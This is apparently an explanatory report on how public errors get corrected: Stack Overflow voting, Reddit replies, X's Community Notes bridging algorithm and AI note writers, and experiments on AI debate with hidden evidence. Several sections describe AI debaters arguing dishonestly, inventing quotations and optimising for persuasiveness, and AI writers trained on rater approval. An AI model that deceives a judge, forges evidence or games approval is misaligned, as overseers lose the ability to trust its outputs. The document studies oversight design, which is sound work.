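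A bot posts such notices when it finds a citation to a retracted paper, and editors tended to remove the flagged citations or add a warning sooner. Corrections took longer for papers that other scientists had cited frequently, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. The bot's association with faster correction suggests that a large part of the problem is getting a known objection to the right page.

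### Why votes can reward insecure code

On Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, the person who asks a question can mark one answer as accepted. Other users can vote answers up or down. Each upvote earns the answer's author ten points of reputation, and users with enough reputation gain privileges such as editing other people's posts.

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether these signals identify secure code. They extracted 25,855 pieces of apparently security-related Java code from answers posted between 2008 and 2017, and kept those with close copies elsewhere on the site. They labelled this code by hand, using a list of known insecure practices, and found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

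| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views | 18,713 | 36,508 |
| Average copies in each group of similar code | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Of the 536 accepted answers examined, 239 (45%) were insecure. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted, wrote 72 of the answers, and 26 of these were insecure. The sample covers only duplicated Java code, so these shares may not hold for the whole site.

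The insecure answers scored higher partly because they had about twice as many views. Dividing the average scores by the average views gives 0.38 points per thousand views for insecure answers and 0.27 for secure ones. The insecure answers' score is therefore about 40% higher per view, compared with nearly three times as high before accounting for views.

A probable explanation is that programmers can see whether code runs much more easily than whether it is safe. When a program connects to a server, it should check the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity. If the check fails, the programmer sees an error. One of Chen and colleagues' examples removes the error by trusting every certificate, which also lets an attacker impersonate the server. A voter who tries the code sees a working connection and no sign of the danger. Among answers about such encrypted connections, 70%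 were insecure.

Voters may therefore judge accurately whether code runs but not whether it is secure. Adding more voters would make the score a more reliable measure of whether the code runs, but it could also make a user who wants secure code more confident in an insecure answer. Chen and colleagues add that the reputation system encourages people to paste the same code under many questions, since each copy can earn more points.

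Readers who do notice a flaw can leave a comment. But *RAG-Reflect* (2026) explains that comments don't affect the commenter's reputation, so the site rewards popular answers but not pointing out their flaws. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites a finding that authors or other users edited only 4.6% of answers after a comment. Many comments need no edit, so this figure doesn't measure how often people ignored valid objections. Later readers can still see the comment, but anyone who copies only the code will miss it.

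Edits can also introduce new flaws. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) describes an analysis of 94,994 edited Python answers in which the edits introduced new security vulnerabilities in 20.5% of cases. Those edits may still have fixed other problems, since an editor can repair the bug that readers complained about while adding a security flaw that nobody tests for.

### Replies on social media

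Nieman Lab (2017) reports a field experiment on Reddit in which the researcher Nathan Matias tested messages that encouraged people to fact-check news stories. The messages lowered the stories' scores, which influence how prominently Reddit displays them. When the message also suggested downvoting the stories, the effect essentially disappeared. Some readers may have resented the suggestion and done the opposite, but Matias had no data on individual votes to test this. The scores also don't measure whether anyone believed the stories less.

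A correction in a reply reaches only the people who read that far, and the exchange often ends there. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied challenges in five Reddit communities, identifying them by phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". On average, 58.8% of challenges drew a reply, and the challenged author returned in 40.9% of cases.

Estimates of how often the author then resolved the issue vary widely with the method used. A search for a strict list of phrases found a direct repair after 2.6% of challenges. Two AI judges, looking for any substantive repair in a sample of 500 exchanges, put the rate at 22.2% and 47.4%. A repair could be an admission of error or evidence for the original claim, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the challenges were right. Their figures measure how often people answer objections, which is necessary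 for correction, but they don't show that readers ended up closer to the truth.

A reply can also "correct" a true post with a falsehood, and a reader who can't check either statement may find the false correction as convincing as a true one. An experiment that shows people only true corrections of false posts can measure the correction rate but not the reversal rate.

Suppose readers believe whatever a post says until a reply challenges it, and that any challenge changes 30% of their minds. If 80 of 100 challenges are right, the replies correct 24% of all readers and mislead 6%. If only 30 are right, they correct 9% and mislead 21%. Readers are equally open to persuasion in both cases, so the difference depends entirely on the share of challenges that are right. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, tries to increase that share by having people rate corrections before most readers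 see them.

### When objections are likely to be right

Errors are easiest to correct when someone can show them to a non-expert. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, and in many of them the numbers differed by just one, often in a date. When two such statements are side by side, nearly anyone can see that they can't both be right, although deciding which is wrong may take research.

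Finding the conflicting statement is harder. Semnani and colleagues asked eight experienced editors to look for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE's help and in another with any other tools they liked. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, but it supports having an AI system search for possible errors and people examine the evidence.

Other errors need informed readers to catch them, and a large audience may contain very few. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six older studies of code posted on the site, using newer data. Four gave significantly different results. The two that held up concerned the misuse of cryptography in Java, and Jallow and Bugiel suggest that only specialists can recognise and fix such mistakes. The share of C and C++ code that was vulnerable had grown, so people were adding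 flaws faster than they removed them.

When an answer stays online, someone who can correct it may find it years later. One C++ answer from January 2013 contained three weaknesses. All three were still there in December 2018, but an edit had removed two by July 2020. The delay mattered to everyone who had already copied the code, because editing the answer does not change those copies.

A record also does little if the author never looks at it again. Zhang and colleagues compared the Reddit communities with Moltbook, a forum where AI agents talk to one another, during its first weeks in early 2026. Challenged agents returned in only 1.2% of cases. The few that did often gave substantive answers, so the agents were capable of writing a correction. An AI debate avoids this problem by requiring each side to reply. An audit of AI agents working in public should check whether they see the objections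 to their work.

Assigning a critic ensures that someone objects, but it also creates pressure to object when nothing is wrong. When Bayer told ChatGPT to find at least one error in each article, it objected to every article, including the three in which Bayer could confirm no errors. Over the first 30 articles, Bayer agreed with 37 objections, disagreed with 13, and found five inconclusive or not applicable. For some of the false objections, ChatGPT had apparently misread the page and said text was missing when it was there. For another, it relied on an ancient historian and missed the modern book that supported the article's date.

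Bayer could reject these objections because of long experience as an editor and hours spent with the sources. A judge without either might have accepted all 13. Similarly, people could not confirm 21 of CLAIRE's 44 flags. Designers of an AI critic should therefore allow "no error found" as an answer, reward it when it is correct, and penalise false objections. They should also test the critic on work known to be sound, because a critic that objects to everything would score well on a test made only of errors.

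Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what can happen when an AI system both raises objections and decides the outcome. Musk said that xAI had asked its chatbot Grok to review a million Wikipedia articles and correct their mistakes. The resulting articles are labelled "fact-checked by Grok", according to the European fact-checking network EDMO. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that many entries were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that the additions and changes were error-prone. For example, PolitiFact reported that Grokipedia's entry on the singer Feist added that her father died in May 2021, but cited a ranking of indie rock songs published in 2017, when he was still alive.

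## Deciding which public corrections to show: Community Notes

In Community Notes, volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a correction to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers use the term bridging for ranking content by this kind of agreement instead of by simple majority. The programme started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so outside researchers can check how it works.

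### How a note gets displayed

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), volunteers need a verified phone number, a clean record and at least six months of activity on X. New contributors can only rate notes. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) explains that they can write notes after helping five notes reach a verdict.

A contributor who objects to a post writes a note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. Helpful notes appear beneath the post, Not Helpful notes stay hidden, and the rest stay in a queue labelled Needs More Ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour, and most notes keep the status they have at two weeks.

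### The model behind bridging

The algorithm looks for the set of numbers that best predicts every rating. Twitter staff introduced the model in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022):

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u.
- i_n is the helpfulness of note n after the model has accounted for everything else. This number decides whether the note appears.
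- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single line.
- f_n is the note's viewpoint on the same line.

The product f_u f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar values of f_u, although the algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

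To appear, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. Suppose μ is 0.5 and four raters have no particular leniency, so i_u is 0 for each. Three lean right and one leans left.

| Rater | Viewpoint f_u | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dina | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for the three right-leaning raters and 0 for Dina:

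0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

For note A, the solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. The note has 75% of the vote, but viewpoint explains all of its support, so it misses the threshold. Three more right-leaning supporters would raise its share to 86% but leave i_n at 0. For note B, which Dina also liked, the solution is i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, which puts i_n above the threshold.

The real algorithm adds a penalty that pulls all these numbers towards zero. The penalty is five times heavier on i_n than on the viewpoints, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

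i_n = r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r is the average amount by which they exceed what the model predicts from the raters' leniency and viewpoints. Note B has an r of 0.5, so its four ratings would give it a score of 0.15. It would need 36 ratings with the same r to reach 0.40.

### What changed when bridging replaced majority rule

X introduced bridging at the end of February 2022. Until then, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be positive, so the old "majority rule" was a supermajority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it.

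Contributors became less divided into two camps, with their score falling from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 means no more division than chance would produce. However, the share of negative relationships between raters and note authors rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that newcomers may find it easier to earn writing rights by spotting obvious flaws than by checking that a note's sources support it. Fewer notes also received a verdict under the new rule.

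The study could not establish that bridging caused these changes, because the number of raters roughly doubled over the same period. But the polarisation result held among contributors who were active both before and after the new rule, which a banner had told them about.

The notes themselves did not clearly improve. Independent evaluators rated 80 notes from each period and preferred the later ones on average, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The researchers also sampled these notes regardless of whether X had labelled them helpful, so the comparison provides little evidence about which rule selects better notes. Surveys of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. People of different political affiliations found the notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by the 84% rule.

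### Whether the notes are true

Researchers at the University of California San Diego checked a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*.

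The subject was narrow, since only 1.4% of the 45,783 notes from that year mentioned COVID-19 vaccines, and about half of the sampled notes concerned side effects. Note writers could draw on an unusually large body of research and official guidance. Comparable sources may not exist for a claim about a politician's motives or a battle still under way. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how much the rating rule contributed, because careful writers may have produced accurate notes before anyone rated them.

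Evidence on political notes is weaker. Laprevotte cites an earlier comparison in which notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed, but that comparison did not focus on politics. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never appeared. That figure measures how many accurate notes the system failed to show. An auditor would also need to know how many of the displayed political notes were wrong.

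Raters on both sides can find a note helpful even if it is false. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a well-sourced note because it sounds combative, and accept a poorly sourced one because it fits their assumptions. Bridging discounts support that comes from one camp's beliefs, but not support that comes from beliefs both camps hold. If all four raters in the example shared a misconception, a false note that agreed with it would get the same score as note B, while a true note that contradicted it would get four ratings of 0 and an i_n of −0.5.

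The camps also depend on which disagreements the model can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of the left-right divide. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two raters with the same politics may disagree about a health agency's figures, and X's model gives a note no credit for appealing to both.

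Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those with the least disagreement along this second line and 11.7% of those with the most. Some of the notes it didn't display may have been lower in quality. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should display notes that divide raters mainly along the second line, since using a model with both lines would also require deciding which divides a note must bridge.

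### Effects on readers and on posts

Wojcik and colleagues randomly assigned Twitter users to see notes on potentially misleading posts. People who saw a note were less likely to agree with the post's claims, and the effect was about as large as that of journalists' fact-checks. Much of this effect did not appear in people's judgments of the post's accuracy, so studies that measure only perceived accuracy may underestimate the effect of notes.

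Drolsbach and colleagues found that people also trust notes that explain the problem more than they trust generic misinformation labels. But readers who trust notes more will presumably also be more likely to believe a false one, which would raise the reversal rate.

Most of the large effects concern sharing. X's Community Notes team cites two studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The other found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and increased the odds of authors deleting them by 103%. This is less than a doubling of the probability. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts without a note, about 18% would do so with one.

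Reposts and deletions show that people reacted to the note, but not that anyone changed their mind. An author may delete a post out of embarrassment, and a reader may decline to share it while still believing it.

Timing also limits a note's total effect. Laprevotte cites findings that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement. If a note halves the remaining engagement, it prevents about a tenth of the total. This may help explain why a study of the programme's staggered launch found limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

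### Why most notes never appear

A report by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, cited by Stewart and colleagues, found that 8.3% of proposed notes were displayed. Other counts range from 9% to 11%, depending on the period and on whether the researchers excluded notes with very few ratings.

Most of the notes that are not shown are still undecided. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes for the R Street Institute, a think tank that argues against stricter regulation of platforms. Raters had rejected 4.1% of the human-written notes, and 79.5% still needed more ratings. Some of these had dozens of mostly positive ratings, but a filter blocked them because the support came mainly from one side.

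Other notes only needed more ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that met every main condition except the score threshold. A third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many will not get them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after their first day. Small language communities have the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 7.8% of Greek notes and would display 11.7%, slightly above the global average, if Greek notes received as many ratings as others.

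Displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to earlier work that Bertani and colleagues cite, whereas half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. Purnell's more recent figure, a median of 6.3 hours for human-written notes, isn't directly comparable because it measures the time from when someone writes the note to its first verdict.

Bridging is least likely to produce a verdict on the subjects that divide people most. In Purnell's data, X displayed 5.7% of human-written political notes, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, studied 13 countries and concluded that Community Notes systematically leaves polarising content uncorrected around elections. Low coverage can also mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite evidence that attaching warnings to some false headlines makes the unmarked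 ones look more accurate.

Volunteers sometimes rely on professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite estimates that at least 5% of English notes, and 7% of displayed ones, link to a professional fact-check. The Maldita.es report found that notes with such a link were displayed 12% of the time, compared with 8.3% overall. Volunteers therefore rely little on fact-checkers directly, though they also cite news reports that fact-checkers may have influenced. This reliance matters because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was one of the fact-checking organisations' two largest sources of income in 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking partnerships and use a version of Community Notes instead.

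Meta's version has had similar trouble. It published only 6% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte, who cites a March 2026 opinion from Meta's Oversight Board. In the same opinion, the Board called the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to other countries. TikTok and YouTube have also piloted such features.

### Biased and coordinated ratings

Raters tend to approve notes from their own side and reject notes from the other. Bridging corrects for this when raters follow their usual patterns, but it is less reliable when they coordinate. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and other research finding that accounts could exploit bridging by posing as opposing camps that agree.

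Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an attempt to suppress a note on a post by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note was rated helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day it had lost its helpful status. Researchers found at least twenty more such appeals from this channel and one other.

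The timing suggests that the campaign worked but doesn't prove it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) points out that notes may disappear because they are unhelpful, or because being displayed attracts biased and coordinated ratings. To tell these apart, an auditor could compare ratings from before and after a note appeared and have someone check the note independently.

### Publishing by precedent and other repairs

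X has tried to make the system faster. According to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), public criticism of the delays prompted a new scoring pilot in November 2025. That month X also began using a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that publishes a note if its support is at least as strong as that of notes X has already published. The rule describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the political line: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from strongly partisan raters. It publishes a new note on these conditions:

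1. The note does at least as well as five earlier published notes on all eight numbers.
2. No rejected note does at least as well as the new note on all eight.
3. Its total support exceeds a minimum, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

Under the current rule, a mildly positive rating can push a note further below the threshold, because each rating also raises the amount of support the note needs. Positive ratings can never count against a note under Laprevotte's rule.

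In a test on 857,256 past notes, the rule would have published 75% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. It would have published the notes it shared with X a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from users to whom X had shown notes at random. For the added notes, 86% of these ratings were positive, about the same as for notes that only X published but below the 91% for all of X's published notes.

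The rule would also make it harder to suppress notes through manipulation but easier to get them published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of targeted notes instead of 24.4%, while five accounts working together could get 17.7% of targeted notes published instead of 4.0%. Even without manipulation, a rule based on precedent will repeat any errors in the earlier decisions. If raters have accepted false notes that suited both camps, the rule will publish more of them when the evidence is similar. The test also could not show how publishing a note earlier would affect its later ratings.

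### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI systems that write notes, while human contributors still decide which ones appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same group of posts.

X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI writer was at a disadvantage because it could write notes only on posts that enough users had already flagged. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. AI notes had a median of only 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

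On average, individual raters preferred the AI notes, but the preference varied with their politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still did slightly better but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

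The reasons raters gave are more informative about accuracy. Raters praised the sources and neutral language of AI notes more often than those of human notes, and called AI notes argumentative less often. But they marked AI and human notes as incorrect at about the same rate. They were also more likely to call AI notes unnecessary, often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to be in sourcing and presentation, which are useful but could also make a false note more convincing.

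Purnell found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. This gap is much larger than the one between Li and Bakker's display rates, and in the opposite direction. It was larger still for political notes, with 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes displayed. These figures compare notes on different posts, and the choice of posts probably explains much of the gap. X also displayed 18% of human notes on the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, twice the overall rate for human notes in Purnell's data.

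AI writers have since become central to the programme. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 a single system, run by X's own team, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, and that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human-written proposal. The system extends coverage, but it also replaces some of a varied group of authors, and its mistakes may recur across thousands of posts.

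The team trained one of the system's writing models on what people had previously found helpful. Other models predict which drafts raters will like, and the system deletes notes with poor early ratings. This resembles the training on human approval that made language models more convincing but not more accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Raters with different views are probably harder to fool than a single judge, but Miller and colleagues evaluated the system by display rates, speed and use of raters' time, not by independent checks of accuracy.

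### What agreement across camps offers AI oversight

Suppose contributors propose 100 accurate notes and 100 inaccurate ones, and each of two camps approves 80% of the accurate notes and 30% of the inaccurate ones. If one camp alone decides, 80 accurate and 30 inaccurate notes appear, so 73% of displayed notes are accurate. If both camps must approve and they judge independently, 64 accurate and 9 inaccurate notes appear, so 88% are accurate. Requiring both camps' approval therefore keeps out 21 more inaccurate notes, but also 16 more accurate ones.

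If both camps instead accept the same 30 inaccurate notes, requiring agreement removes none of them but still removes 16 accurate notes. The accuracy of displayed notes then falls to 68%, below what one camp achieved alone. An AI oversight process that requires agreement should therefore use judges who make different mistakes, and political disagreement is only a rough sign that they do. AI judges may be worse suited to this than people, since their errors tend to be similar and they may have no stable camps for a model like X's to identify.

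Designers also have to decide what to do when judges disagree. X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes judged helpful minus the number judged unhelpful, divided by the number that have a verdict or enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. A true note still lowers the hit rate if raters split over it. The rule saves volunteers' time but gives AI writers a reason to avoid correcting contentious falsehoods. X's system already skips posts that it predicts are unlikely to get a displayed note.

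The same could happen to an AI system trained only on questions its judges agree about. It would get little practice on contested questions, and if disagreement counted as failure, it would learn to avoid them. Developers could instead send a sample of the split verdicts to experts and use their answers in training. They should also send some unanimous verdicts, because a mistake that every judge shares would not produce a disagreement.

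## Letting debaters show the judge evidence

Someone rating a note on X can usually follow its link and read the source. In most experiments on AI debate, the debaters can read the full story or article, but the judge sees only the passages they choose to quote. Debate has helped judges most reliably in experiments with this setup.

### Why rivals reveal what the other side leaves out

Economists had a theory of this long before AI researchers tested it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed decision-makers who depend on people with a stake in the outcome, as a regulator depends on lobbyists. In the basic case, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what evidence a party could have shown may then learn the truth from that party alone, by assuming that anything missing is unfavourable.

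When parties compete, a decision-maker who takes all evidence at face value can still decide correctly if, for every possible wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove it is right.

Suppose a small-claims judge must decide what a builder owes a homeowner for a leaking roof. The judge knows nothing about roofs and just adds up the documents. These are two repair bills, for £3,000 and £2,000, and a dated photograph proving that £1,500 of the damage was there before the builder arrived. Both parties have copies of everything.

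| Who presents evidence | What the judge sees | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowner only | Both bills | £5,000 |
| Builder only | The photograph | £0 |
| Both | Both bills and the photograph | £3,500 |

The judge reaches the right figure without suspecting anyone of holding back, because each party has a reason to show what the other leaves out. But competition brings out evidence only if someone who benefits from showing it has it. If the homeowner had the only copy of the photograph, the award would be £1,500 too high.

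Now suppose the parties can forge documents. The builder forges a second photograph to blame another £3,500 of damage on an earlier storm, and the award falls to zero. The homeowner can call it a fake, but the judge has no way to check, so the homeowner does better by forging a bill for £6,000, which raises the award to that amount. The outcome depends on who is willing to forge more rather than on the real documents.

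Forgery does less harm when it is expensive. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models legal evidence that costs more or less to produce depending on what the party did. If a convincing fake photograph costs £5,000, a builder will not buy one to save £3,500. The paper is about deterring misconduct, but the same difference in cost can help a judge who wants the truth. But a language model can invent a quotation for almost nothing, so a debate about a hidden text needs some other barrier to forgery. Irving and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018, noting that it is useless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

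### Short debates that did not help

Most tests of debate with hidden evidence use QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues used for sandwiching. The earliest of these tests, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), did not fully hide the stories. Its judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with each one. Fourteen experienced writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for right and wrong answers, and supported each with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges had only the story on some questions, the story and the excerpts on others, and the story, excerpts and arguments on the rest.

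Excerpts improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. For about half the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The pattern was the same for the other questions, for which the researchers had chosen the wrong answer by a different method. One possible reason the arguments didn't help is that their writers worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

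The same group then added replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), with ten writers producing counter-arguments to the original arguments. The 16 judges, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with excerpts alone, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.

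These differences were not statistically significant, so the arguments may have done no harm. When the researchers changed the incentives to favour abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure, judges gave wrong answers about 13% to 14% of the time after the second round, with or without arguments. But judges who can skim the story need the debaters less, so both experiments are a weak test of whether debate can supply missing facts.

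### Skilled human debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software certified as verbatim. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

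The judge's score rewarded honest probabilities and short debates:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally assigned to the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who requests two more rounds scores about −0.25 if they end at 90% on the right answer, and about −3.42 if they end at 90% on the wrong one.

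| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human debaters | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

In 91% of debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%, so nearly all the information came from the debaters. Debate between humans was the only format in which the average judge scored better than they would have by answering 50% at the start.

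The human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the human debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer. But in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, as in the roof example. However, in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

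GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges of its consultancies were right only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer but 87% when it argued for the wrong one, so an opponent had little to add.

The comparison between human debate and human consultancy was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over the months. The 10-point difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

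### Language models with checked quotations

By the following year, models could debate well enough to help the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models debate QuALITY questions for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. The judge could not read the story.

Khan and colleagues used a simple program to prevent forgery. When a debater marks words as a quotation, the program searches the story for exactly those words and labels the quotation verified if it finds them and unverified if it does not. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. A debater can still leave out inconvenient passages or misinterpret the ones it quotes, but it cannot pass off invented text as verified. This puts the debaters in much the same position as the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's basic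 case. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no help and having the full text. For the human results, the researchers trained and tested 30 people and kept 21 as judges. Letting these judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

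Judge accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive. To vary persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues used four language models and had some of them write up to 32 drafts of each argument. Another model, which had not seen the story, picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 such debaters. Choosing among drafts made debaters more persuasive on both sides, but it helped more when they argued for the right answer.

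This is probably because the story contains better evidence for the right answer, so a more capable honest debater finds more to quote, while a more capable dishonest debater soon runs out of real passages. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters invented more quotations. When human judges judged a debate wrongly, the most common cause was a weak case from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly.

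In consultancy, the same selection for persuasiveness lowered accuracy, because no opponent could quote the passages that a more skilful liar left out. But picking the best of several drafts optimises for persuasiveness less strongly than training a model to win. All the models had also been trained in ways that favour honesty, so they may have been worse at lying than a deceptive model would be.

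### When the judge already has the evidence

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate's effect on judges who lack a text with its effect on judges who lack skill, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had everything the debaters had. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters throughout. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

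| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The researchers relied most on the results from the two middle judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so they had no skill that it lacked. In the ninth task, which included images that everyone could see, debate made no significant difference. The judges had not practiced judging debates, and the researchers suspect that a little training would improve the results.

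The way such experiments weaken the judge affects what they can show. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that hiding a text from the judge does not reduce its ability to reason. Using a weaker model as the judge imitates a gap in reasoning, but that model may follow the arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

Researchers at New York University tried to get around this by using judges who were intelligent but could not read code. They showed the judges an entire short program, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output was correct. The judges could also search the web. Language models made the arguments in both debate and consultancy.

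The researchers ran two pilots and then dropped the project. Each pilot consisted of ten debates and ten consultancies, with five judges who had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. In the first, which used easier programs, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for wrong outputs. For the second, the researchers switched to harder programs and to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying. They removed the hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps, but the model still made obvious mistakes. It also made them when arguing for the right answer on hard programs.

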